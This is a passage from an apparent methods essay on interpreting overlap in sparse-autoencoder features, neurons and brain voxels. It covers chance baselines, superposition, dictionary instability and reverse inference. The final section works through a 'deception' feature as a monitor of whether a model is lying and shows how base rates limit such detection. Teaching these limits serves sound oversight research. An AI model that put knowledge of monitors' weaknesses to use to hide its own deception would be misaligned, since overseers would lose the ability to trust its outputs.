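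A significance test based on set sizes would not catch this. Chung and colleagues subtract the chance level from the observed score and test whether the difference is larger than random variation allows. With 199 features in each set, random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so a score of 0.34 would lie more than 60 standard deviations above chance. The sets really do overlap more than independent sets would, but only because the same 100 features belong to both, whatever the inputs are. To correct for this, a researcher needs each feature's own probability of being active. If feature i has probability pᵢ on one input and qᵢ on the other, the chance level is roughly

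J(chance) ≈ Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ (pᵢ + qᵢ − pᵢqᵢ)

Permanent features can inflate a score without accounting for all of it. If two inputs in this example scored 0.50, they would share about 133 features, including 33 that are not permanent. Excluding the permanent features would reduce the score to 0.20, still 40 times the chance level for the remaining features.

Real dictionaries do contain very frequent features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the two most frequent features in SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 always tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly so later in the text, and the other was active on about 35%, more so near the beginning.

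SAE features that are active on many tokens reflect something in the model itself, though researchers long suspected that they were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B with features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. It removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent features, whereas removing an equal number of rarer features had no such effect. A better SAE would therefore probably not get rid of the frequent features.

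Researchers often count a feature as active in a text if it is active on any token. Under this rule, even a feature that is active on only 10% of tokens would count as active in 96% of 30-token texts (1 − 0.9³⁰) if tokens were independent. When Karne took the maximum over the tokens of each sentence, similarity came close to 1 and no longer cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Karne's main results therefore use only the last token of each sentence.

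### A saturated dictionary

When researchers pool many texts for each task, each task's set of active features may contain nearly every feature that is ever active. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, studied two models that process images and text and send each other arrays of numbers instead of written messages. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on these messages and recorded which features were active in nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and programming. Only 50 of the features were ever active, and mean similarity over the 36 pairs of benchmarks was 0.906 (range 0.878 to 0.922).

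The chance level depends on the 50 active features, because the other 4,046 were never realistic candidates for either set. Two random sets of 47 drawn from those 50 would score about 0.89, and two sets of 48 would score about 0.92. All but one of the 36 observed scores lie in that range. Even if two sets of 47 differed as much as possible, they would still share 44 features and score 0.88. Counting all 4,096 features as candidates would put the chance level for two sets of 48 at about 0.006, making a score of 0.906 look like overwhelming evidence of sharing.

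This calculation is only an illustration, because Wu and Zhu do not report how many features each benchmark used. Some of their scores, such as 0.901, are impossible for two subsets of 50 features, so they may be averages over several comparisons.

Wu and Zhu warn that saturation and unequal numbers of messages may inflate the scores, and that establishing shared meaning would require comparison with random sets of the same size. They also note that the 50 features could reflect repeated token positions or a failure in the SAE's training instead of a compact shared code. Dictionaries of every size from 128 to 4,096 ended up with 50 active features, so dictionary size does not seem to cause the limit. Comparing how often each feature is active in each benchmark, not just whether it is ever active, would be more informative.

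### Translations and the length of the text

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares the features active on translated paragraphs and uses unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, which makes it much less vulnerable to these problems. It found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Common tokens are an unlikely explanation, since these pairs do not share an alphabet. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that shared circuitry increases with model scale. The overlap measurement cannot establish this alone, because it counts active features without tracing how they affect each other, although Anthropic also intervened on features across languages. Each model also has its own feature dictionary, so a comparison of two models must account for each one's score on unrelated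 texts.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to these results and found that similarity increased with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. The additional overlap might come from spurious activations or features for position in the text, which are unrelated to meaning. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation as it processes more text, so that its representations of the English and French versions have more in common later in the text.

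Overlap should increase somewhat with text length because longer texts give each feature more opportunities to be active. If every feature were active on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, two unrelated texts of 30 tokens would score about 0.015. They would score 0.15 at 300 tokens and 0.46 at 1,000. Real features tend to be active on several tokens in the same passage, which would make the increase slower.

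Jermyn and Gurnee therefore compared single sentences, whose average length does not depend on their position in the paragraph. The last sentences tended to overlap more than the first in matched English and French paragraphs, and less in unrelated paragraphs. They regard both results as evidence for a fuller representation, though they present the work as preliminary.

The test counts against the rival explanation that features for late positions were responsible. If they were, unrelated last sentences should also have overlapped more than unrelated first sentences, but they overlapped less. The test cannot show why similarity increased with length in the original measurement, because it compares sentences of similar length and so removes the effect of accumulating features over more tokens. Accumulation and a fuller representation may both have contributed.

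Spurious activations could also produce the same pattern. Jermyn and Gurnee suggest that some features may be weakly active when the model has low confidence, and a model is presumably less confident at the start of a text. Suppose that every sentence activates 100 features related to its meaning, and that translations share 60 of these while unrelated sentences share 5. Suppose that a first sentence also activates 50 spurious features and a last sentence 10, and that any two sentences in the same position share half of their spurious features.

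| Sentences compared | First sentences | Last sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 85/215 = 0.40 | 65/155 = 0.42 |
| Unrelated | 30/270 = 0.11 | 10/210 = 0.05 |

Under this alternative, overlap between translations rises and overlap between unrelated sentences falls, as Jermyn and Gurnee found, even though the representation of meaning is no fuller at the end. Their results fit a fuller representation well, but they do not rule out this alternative. Running the same last sentence after its own paragraph and after an unrelated paragraph of equal length would help distinguish the two explanations. The sentence's position and wording would be identical, so any difference in overlap between the translations would have to come from what the earlier text was about.

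### Common causes other than the computation of interest

Even a comparison with unrelated texts leaves several explanations open. In Karne's main comparison, English sentences had a mean similarity across layers of 0.39 with their Russian paraphrases and 0.13 with unrelated Russian sentences of similar length. At layer 31, about 22 of 16,384 features were active on each text, so the formula for random sets gives a chance level of only 0.0007. The score for unrelated sentences is nearly 200 times that. One likely reason is that Karne recorded features only on the last token, which is a period in most of the sentences.

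With 22 features in each set, a score of 0.13 means about five shared features, and a score of 0.39 means about 12. The seven additional features must reflect something the original sentence shares with a paraphrase but not with an unrelated sentence. That could be its meaning, but a paraphrase also has the same topic, numbers, people and places. Sentences on the same topic but with different meanings would be a stricter comparison.

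Serbian's two alphabets provide good evidence about the effect of shared tokens. Changing the alphabet replaces most of the tokens but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same, and similarity in Gemma-3-27B was still 0.73. The Cyrillic versions had more tokens, but Karne found that the difference in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in similarity. A high score therefore does not require shared tokens, although they may raise the score in other studies.

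**Position** is another common cause of overlap. Two prompts of similar length may activate the same position features at the end, whatever the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B and found that features shared by nine or more of them were concentrated in the early to middle layers. They take this as support for the view that early layers convert text into language-independent representations of meaning. But their method considers only features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and features this common are unlikely to represent a specific topic. Sun and colleagues found that features for position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10 in Gemma-2-2B, so some of the features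 shared across languages may also track position.

The form of the output can also produce overlap, especially in late layers. Sun and colleagues describe a feature in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on 16% of tokens. Of the 100 output tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. A question about the capital of Italy and one about the painter of *The Night Watch* could both activate it, because the answers are "Rome" and "Rembrandt".

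Two tasks may also share features because both are difficult. In the same layer, Sun and colleagues found two opposing features whose combined activity correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Ablating them changed that uncertainty. Two otherwise unrelated tasks could share these features if the model is unsure of the answer in both, and ablating the features would then affect both outputs. Showing that both outputs depend on the features would therefore not rule out difficulty as the cause of the overlap.

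### Features in untrained networks

Overlap might also come from the text and the architecture, without any contribution from what the model has learned. Researchers can examine this by replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

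- the normal trained model
- a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a version with random weights except for the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the model's input and output
- the model as it was before training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred

For each SAE, they had another language model label 100 features and tested how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained network scored noticeably higher than the random one.

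The features were different, however. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, in late layers as well as early ones, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens as depth increased. A plausible explanation is that language already has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from most texts, and random weights preserve much of it. Heap and colleagues leave the cause open. They also stress that SAEs may still find something of interest in trained models, but that good average scores for labels are not enough to show it.

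The results of Heap and colleagues imply that a feature can be active in two tasks even when the network has learned nothing about either, although they did not measure overlap between tasks. For example, a feature for the token "bank" in a random network would be active in questions about loans and in questions about rivers, and its label could still be accurate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods, including some that use causal interventions. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain imaging analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Correcting for multiple testing removes the salmon result, but not some of the results from random neural networks, because those effects are large compared with chance. They look unimpressive only when compared with the effects in another random network.

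### Choosing a baseline

No single baseline deals with all these problems. A researcher has to choose one for each explanation that could account for the overlap.

| Possible explanation | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| The sets are large | Random sets of the same sizes, drawn only from features that are ever active |
| Some features are active on almost any text | Unrelated inputs, or random sets that keep each feature's own frequency |
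| Longer texts activate more features | Unrelated inputs of the same length |
| The tasks share tokens, positions or an output format | Inputs with the same tokens and layout that do not require the computation |
| Both tasks are difficult | Other tasks on which the model is equally uncertain |
| The text or architecture produces the overlap without learning | The same analysis, with a newly trained SAE, on a random version of the model |

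The baseline has to match the main comparison in every respect except the one under study. Karne's comparison of Serbian and Russian did not meet this requirement. Translations between the two languages, both in Cyrillic, had a mean similarity of 0.50, but the baseline paired Serbian sentences in Cyrillic with unrelated Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet. The higher score for translations could therefore come partly from their common alphabet. Pairing the Cyrillic Serbian sentences with unrelated Russian ones would have kept the alphabet the same.

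A more basic limitation of random networks as a baseline is that they have no learned features for the format of an answer or for uncertainty about it. If two tasks overlap much more in the trained model than in its random version, training probably contributed to the overlap, but the extra overlap may come only from general features, such as one that signals the model is unsure.

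## When one unit serves several functions

Baselines can show that two tasks share more units than set size, text length or difficulty would produce, but not what happens inside a shared unit. If one voxel or neuron takes part in two separate processes, two tasks can overlap completely in that unit without sharing any process. Neuroscientists have studied this problem longest because their units are coarse.

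### Neighboring regions that look like one

The right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, becomes more active when people read about someone else's beliefs, and also when they have to shift their attention to a target in an unexpected place. If a single mechanism produced both responses, that would be a surprising discovery about how people understand other minds. Mitchell scanned the same people on both tasks and reported that the two activations overlapped.

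Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) suspected in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* that this overlap came partly from low resolution. Mitchell's voxels measured 3.75 × 3.75 × 6 mm and theirs 1.6 × 1.6 × 2.4 mm, so each of Mitchell's had nearly 14 times the volume. They scanned 21 people, 11 of whom showed a cluster of active voxels for each task. Among these 11, the Jaccard similarity between the two tasks' active voxels averaged 3% and ranged from 0 to 10%. The peak for attention lay about 9 mm above the peak for beliefs.

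The 3% overlap is weaker evidence of separate regions than it seems, because the clusters differed in size. The belief clusters averaged 268 voxels and the attention clusters 52, so even an attention cluster entirely inside a belief cluster would have produced an overlap of only about 19%. A comparison of the group maps avoids this problem by using thresholds chosen to give regions of similar size (82 and 72 voxels). The overlap there was 5%, and the maximum possible was 88%.

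Averaging over people can also create overlap. Suppose that in one person a belief task activates a spot 10 mm along some axis and an attention task activates a spot at 16 mm, while in another person the spots are at 16 and 22 mm. The tasks don't overlap in either person, but on a combined map both activate the spot at 16 mm. Averaging over a region has a similar effect. Scholz and colleagues confirmed Mitchell's finding that the region for each task also responds, on average, to the other task, but they note that a few overlapping voxels may be enough to shift a whole region's average.

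### Patterns across voxels

Multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA) uses the differences among voxels that averaging removes. Peelen and Downing proposed it in 2007 as a way to interpret overlapping activations, because two tasks may activate the same region equally strongly but distribute the activity differently within it. Suppose a region has four voxels, with test statistics of 5, 4, 1 and 0 in task A and 0, 1, 4 and 5 in task B. The average is 2.5 in both tasks, but the correlation across voxels is −1. If both tasks relied on the same cells, the voxels that respond most to A should also tend to respond most to B.

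Scholz and colleagues applied this test to the regions defined from the group data. The pattern for beliefs explained 3% of the variance in the pattern for attention within the belief region, and 1% within the attention region. They take this as evidence of distinct populations of cells. But noise could also produce a near-zero correlation, and the attention effect was so weak that only 12 of the 21 people showed a cluster for it. The separation between the peaks is better evidence, because noise alone would not place attention consistently above beliefs.

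Kim, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies*, applied pattern analysis to a case with much more overlap. They showed 21 people pictures of faces, bodies and houses, and measured activity in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Of the volume that responded more to faces than to houses, 54% in the right hemisphere and 69% in the left also responded more to bodies than to houses. No single voxel in this overlap responded significantly differently to faces and bodies. A classifier could still tell the two apart from the pattern of activity across those voxels, even after Kim and colleagues removed differences in average activity.

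This shows that the overlapping voxels as a group respond differently to faces and bodies, but not that separate processes are at work. A region that used one method to work out how an object's parts are arranged would still produce different patterns for different arrangements. A classifier can use any reliable difference between two conditions, including a difference in the input to a shared process.

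### Physical pain and social rejection

The best-known dispute over such patterns concerns pain. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned people playing a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players eventually stopped throwing them the ball. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, exclusion activated the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, among other regions. Because these regions are associated with the distress of physical pain, Eisenberger and colleagues proposed that the same network processes social pain.

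That study compared exclusion with earlier findings about pain. In 2011, Kross and colleagues tested rejection and physical pain in the same people, who had all recently gone through an unwanted breakup. They applied painful heat, and they elicited rejection by showing participants photographs of their former partners. Brain activity in the two conditions overlapped, even in areas that process the sensory side of pain. *Pain(less) cleansing* describes this as more robust evidence than the ball game study. Testing the same people removes differences between groups, but a voxel active in both conditions may still contain separate populations of cells.

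Woo and colleagues used a similar design in 2014 to compare activity patterns within the overlap. They trained one classifier to distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth and another to distinguish former partners from friends. Both worked on people whose data were not used in training. The patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated in the dorsal anterior cingulate, where the shared account most clearly predicts a common code. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to empathy in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, which reports different patterns for people's own pain and for pain they observe in others.

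Supporters of the shared account can reply that a burn and a breakup feel different, so their patterns have to differ somewhere. Two experiences could share a component, such as distress, and still produce patterns that are easy to tell apart. The claim that pain and rejection *partly* share a neural basis is still made, and *Words hurt* repeated it in 2023. But this weaker claim needs its own evidence, because overlapping activations are equally compatible with no shared component.

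Even the overlap is uncertain. *The salience of self, not social pain* cites one meta-analysis that found activation in the anterior insula during social pain but not reliably in the dorsal anterior cingulate, and another, of 40 studies, that found reliable activation in neither region. It also points out that players in the ball game expect to receive the ball, so exclusion is surprising as well as painful, and the activation could reflect surprise.

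### Training on one task and testing on another

Cross-decoding tests for a shared code more directly. A researcher trains a classifier to distinguish two conditions in one task, then applies it unchanged to the corresponding conditions in another. Jackson and Woolgar (2018) used this design in *Adaptive coding in the human brain*. Twenty-six people sorted spiky objects by the angle of a spike and smooth objects by their breadth, assigning each object to category 1 or 2. A classifier trained to distinguish the categories in one task would succeed in the other only if the brain represented "category 1" similarly for both kinds of object.

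Successful transfer is better evidence than overlap because it shows that one rule for reading the activity works in both tasks. It can still mislead:

- If both tasks raise activity throughout a region, a classifier that merely adds up the voxels will transfer. Researchers can prevent this by removing the average first, as Kim and colleagues did.
- Heartbeat, breathing and other physiological noise can make any two conditions recorded in the same scanning run look alike. Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, therefore left out pairs of conditions from the same run when they measured similarity.
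- Arousal or surprise may have a pattern of its own. If a classifier for pain transferred to the ball game, it might have learned to detect surprise.

A classifier trained to detect one condition can transfer poorly to another even when some of the same cells respond to both. Suppose a region contains three groups of cells. Compared with their control conditions, pain raises activity in the groups by 1, 3 and 0, and rejection raises it by 1, 0 and 3, so the first group responds equally to both. If each group has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best linear classifier for pain gives the groups weights of 1, 3 and 0. Given a pain trial and a control trial, it picks the pain trial about 99% of the time. Given a rejection trial and its control, it picks the rejection trial only about 59% of the time, because rejection raises its score by 1 and pain raises it by 10. A small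 study could easily fail to detect such weak transfer, leading researchers to conclude that pain and rejection have nothing in common.

The same units can also carry unrelated codes. Jackson and Woolgar identified the 10% of voxels that contributed most to distinguishing the angles of spikes and the 10% that contributed most to distinguishing the breadths of objects. Two random sets of this size would share about 10% of their members. In frontal and parietal regions that many demanding tasks activate, the two sets shared more voxels than they did when the labels were shuffled. In visual areas, the codes relied on different voxels. Reusing voxels is a form of overlap, but it does not imply that a classifier for angles could tell wide objects from narrow ones.

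Two tasks can also produce brain activity patterns that are similar but still distinguishable. Levorsen and colleagues had 35 people judge their own traits, judge a friend's, report how pictures made them feel and recall events from their lives. The medial prefrontal cortex was the only brain region where the pattern for self-judgment was both similar to the patterns for the other tasks and distinguishable from them. Each of the other three tasks also explained part of the self-judgment pattern that the remaining two did not. Researchers who ask whether two tasks share a process may therefore need to measure how much the tasks share, which they cannot learn from a list of overlapping voxels.

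Recording from single cells would avoid blending the activity of many neurons, but overlap could still be hard to interpret because one neuron may serve several functions. Jackson and Woolgar describe a study of monkeys that had learned to sort one set of images and then had to sort another. Of the prefrontal neurons that had reflected the original categories, 44% changed their firing to reflect the new ones. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026) reports that one neuron may help an animal recognize what it sees, track its movements and guide a decision at the same time.

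### Superposition in language models

Overlap between a language model's neurons is also ambiguous if each neuron represents several things, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) explain in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* why a network could benefit from this arrangement. Most features are absent from most inputs, and two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little risk of confusion.

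Two neurons are enough to represent three features. Give the features P, Q and R these directions, which are 120° apart:

P = (1, 0), Q = (−0.5, 0.87), R = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect P by taking the dot product of the activations with P's direction and replacing negative results with zero. The dot product is 1 when P is present alone and −0.5 when Q or R is present alone, so the later neuron responds only to P. The scheme works less well when two features occur together, because each then registers at half strength.

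If one task involves only feature Q and another only feature R, both neurons are non-zero in both tasks. The neurons therefore overlap completely, even though the tasks share no features. Voxels present the same problem, except that here the network itself mixes the signals.

Superposition can also hide shared features. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features; the networks in each pair differed only in their random starting points. For features that both networks represented, almost no neuron in one had a close counterpart in the other (the best correlations were mostly below 0.5). If a neuron mixes n features equally, its correlation with a neuron devoted to one of them is at most 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons sharply improved the match between networks with 16 and 32 neurons, though not between those with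 eight.

Features were meant to solve both problems. If each unit stood for one property, overlapping units would at least mean overlapping properties. But there may be several ways for an SAE to divide the activations into properties.

### One pair of activations, three answers

Suppose a model's activation vector is (4, 3, 0) when the model converts temperatures and (4, 0, 3) when it converts currencies. A researcher compares the two tasks using three dictionaries.

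The coarse dictionary has a single feature with direction (1, 0, 0), which the researcher labels "unit conversion". It is active at strength 4 in both tasks, so the Jaccard similarity is 1.

A finer dictionary has two features, "temperature conversion" with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "currency conversion" with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its encoder keeps only the feature that best matches the input. When the model converts temperatures, the input's dot products with these directions are 5 and 3.2, so only "temperature conversion" is active. Only "currency conversion" is active when the model converts currencies, so the two features are never active together and their Jaccard similarity is 0.

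Another dictionary has one feature for each of the three numbers, and two can be active at once. The "conversion" feature is active in both tasks, along with "temperature" in one and "currency" in the other. One of the three features is shared, so the similarity is 0.33.

| Dictionary | Active features per input | Share of squared length rebuilt | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature | 1 | 64% | 1 |
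| Two specific features | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Three separate components | 2 | 100% | 0.33 |

The activations are the same in every row. The coarse dictionary is less accurate than the other two, which are equally accurate. SAE training also rewards using few features, so it favors the dictionary with no overlap, even though the two vectors share a component that makes up most of their length. Whether the tasks share a computation depends on what the rest of the model does with the three numbers in each vector. If later layers use only the first number, they treat the two tasks identically. If they use only the other two, the broad feature in the coarse dictionary is irrelevant to both answers.

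### How the dictionary changes the overlap

In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature from a smaller one with several narrower features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues, who found that features vary with dictionary size and argued that they are not canonical units of analysis. A dictionary can therefore create overlap by being too coarse or conceal it by splitting a shared feature.

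*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, *feature absorption*, in which other features partly capture a concept that should belong to its main feature. Suppose a feature for words beginning with S is active on most such words but not on "snake", because a separate "snake" feature already includes the first-letter information. An alphabetizing task that used only the word "snake" would then seem not to involve first letters. Ghosh and colleagues found that training an SAE on more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

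The random seed used to start training also affects which features an SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the seed. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. Many features recurred in almost every SAE, but a smaller group recurred in almost none.

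Removing a given number of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for the unstable features being active less often. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. A researcher who finds that two tasks share a feature for part of a word should therefore check whether the feature survives retraining.

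Unstable features are not simply noise, however. As a group they covered a similar subspace, meaning the set of all directions that can be made by combining them, from one seed to the next. The SAEs differed in how they divided it up. Let a, b and c be three perpendicular directions of length 1 in one SAE, and suppose another SAE learns these instead:

(2a + 2b − c)/3, (−a + 2b + 2c)/3, (2a − b + 2c)/3

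These are also perpendicular and have length 1, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But none has a cosine above 0.67 with a, b or c, so the rule Gerasimov and colleagues used would find no matches.

One response is to compare the subspaces that two tasks use instead of their individual features. This comparison is more robust but less specific, because two tasks can use different directions in the same subspace. The subspaces can also be large. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied about 60% of the activation space, by a measure of how evenly they spread over the available dimensions, so finding two tasks in the same subspace would be weak evidence that they share computation.

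An SAE can also perform well before its features have stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions only modestly worse than the reference did. So accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another training run would yield the same overlap.

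Finally, Hoang and colleagues compared three types of SAE. The 0.40 overlap between the copying task and the task of matching trigger words to labels came from a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. They applied the other two types to the same layer and prompts, with the same number of features. A ReLU SAE limits activity with a penalty during training, and a Matryoshka SAE learns a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activations by itself. The table shows the pair of in-context tasks with the highest overlap for each type. The numbers of shared features are calculated from the overlap scores and set sizes.

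| Type of SAE | Tasks | Features selected | Shared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Copying, trigger words | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka | Trigger words, translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 |
| ReLU | Trigger words, rule completion | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 |

The ReLU SAE shows the least sharing by Jaccard similarity but the most by number of shared features. The same reversal appears when the tasks are held constant. For trigger words and rule completion, the Matryoshka SAE has a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 with 8 shared features, while the ReLU SAE has 0.13 with 12.

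The ReLU sets also account for less of the model's behavior. Ablating the 25 ReLU features selected for the trigger-word task reduced accuracy to 76.5%, whereas ablating the 14 Matryoshka features reduced it to 19.9%. The ReLU SAE may spread the relevant information over features that Hoang and colleagues' selection rule missed. If so, we can infer little from its low score about how much the tasks share.

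### The dispute over neurons

Neurons avoid these choices because a model has only one set of them. Their supposed drawback is that they mix unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes this, and argues that a single description of a neuron is often vague because the neuron responds to several distinct patterns. The researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 question how common such mixing is.

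Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original function extends to neighboring cases during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might take its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

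Cammarata also trained versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger model had several neurons for them, but they did not combine unrelated concepts. If language models behave the same way, two tasks could overlap less in a larger model simply because its neurons are more specific, which is feature splitting in the model itself.

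Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. On this view, a neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still make one consistent contribution. The paper's figure of about 1% counts cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time, so it does not contradict the older observation that neurons are active on unrelated texts. If a neuron is active with the same sign in two tasks, it pushes the residual stream in the same direction in both, an inference that a shared voxel does not support. This does not show whether the same earlier steps activated the neuron, or whether later layers use its output in the same way.

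Tigges and colleagues zeroed all but the strongest 7.8% of activations among the specialized neurons that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far this result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. Sets that contain a larger share of a model's neurons also overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain 37.9% of the neurons have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.23, compared with 0.12 for sets of 21.5% and 0.04 for sets of 7.8%.

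testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one aim of interpretability was to anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's rarer roles matter for that purpose, and a sample of ordinary text may not reveal them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The percentages also depend on what counts as one function. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which a researcher could treat as one thing or two. A researcher studying whether a model processes both languages in the same way would already be assuming an answer by making that choice. If the idioms count as one function, the neuron appears to have a single function that both languages share, but if they count as two, the same neuron appears to have several functions and the overlap seems accidental.

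## Reverse inference from feature labels

How many functions a unit seems to have depends on how a researcher describes it, and the usual description of an SAE feature is its label. Labels also support an argument that needs only one task:

1. Feature F has the label "deception".
2. F is active while the model answers a question.
3. Therefore the model is deceiving the person who asked.

This is a reverse inference, from a unit's activity to a process. Most claims that two tasks share a process contain one too.

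The label "deception" is ambiguous. A feature with that label may respond to text about deception, such as a plot summary of a spy novel, or to someone else's lies, such as a phishing email that a user has pasted in for checking. To conclude from the feature's activation that the model is lying, we would need the feature to respond to the model's own lies and to little else.

### Language and Broca's area

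Brain imaging experiments mostly test whether an area becomes active when people use a certain mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, observed that in the discussion sections of papers, researchers very often do the reverse and infer the mental process from the activity. In one study, the dorsal striatum became active when people playing an economic game punished players who had cheated. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, the experimenters inferred that punishing was rewarding. In another study, the striatum was more active in rats nursing their pups than in rats given cocaine, and the experimenters concluded that nursing was more rewarding.

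Such arguments are deductively invalid. Rain makes streets wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained. They can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. For a process X and a brain area or feature F,

P(X | F active) = P(F active | X) P(X) / [P(F active | X) P(X) + P(F active | no X) P(no X)]

The theorem is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

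odds of X after seeing F active = odds of X before × P(F active | X) / P(F active | no X)

The last ratio is F's selectivity for X, which statisticians call the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a value of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and more than 10 is strong.

Poldrack applied this to the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Counting those that reported activity within a 20 mm cube in Broca's area gave these figures:

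| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%), so its selectivity, the ratio of these rates, is 2.3. If a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a task involves language, activity in the area raises it to 69%. A starting probability of 50% is often too high, because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task was not designed to engage. If the researcher instead starts from 27%, the share of comparisons in the database that involve language, the probability rises only to 45%.

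How often the area is active when people use language matters only relative to how often it is active otherwise. An area active in every language comparison and in 44% of the others would have the same selectivity of 2.3 and would support the same conclusion. An area active in only 19% of language comparisons but in 1% of the others would raise the probability of language use from 0.5 to 0.95.

Smaller regions were more selective, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. A narrow feature from a large dictionary may likewise be more selective than a broad one from a small dictionary, but it will miss more cases.

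These figures depend on how the database classifies experiments. Poldrack regarded its categories as too coarse, since "language" includes everything from recognizing letters to parsing sentences. Some of the 199 other comparisons may have unintentionally involved language, for instance if people silently named the objects they saw. The area's selectivity for language would then be higher than 2.3.

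### A feature for deception

Suppose the "deception" feature is active in 90% of the passages in which a model deceives and in 5% of the rest. Its selectivity is 18, which counts as strong evidence. If 1% of passages are deceptive, a sample of 10,000 contains 100 deceptive passages and 9,900 honest ones. The feature is active in 90 of the deceptive passages and 495 of the honest ones, so the model is deceiving in about 15% of the 585 passages where the feature is active.

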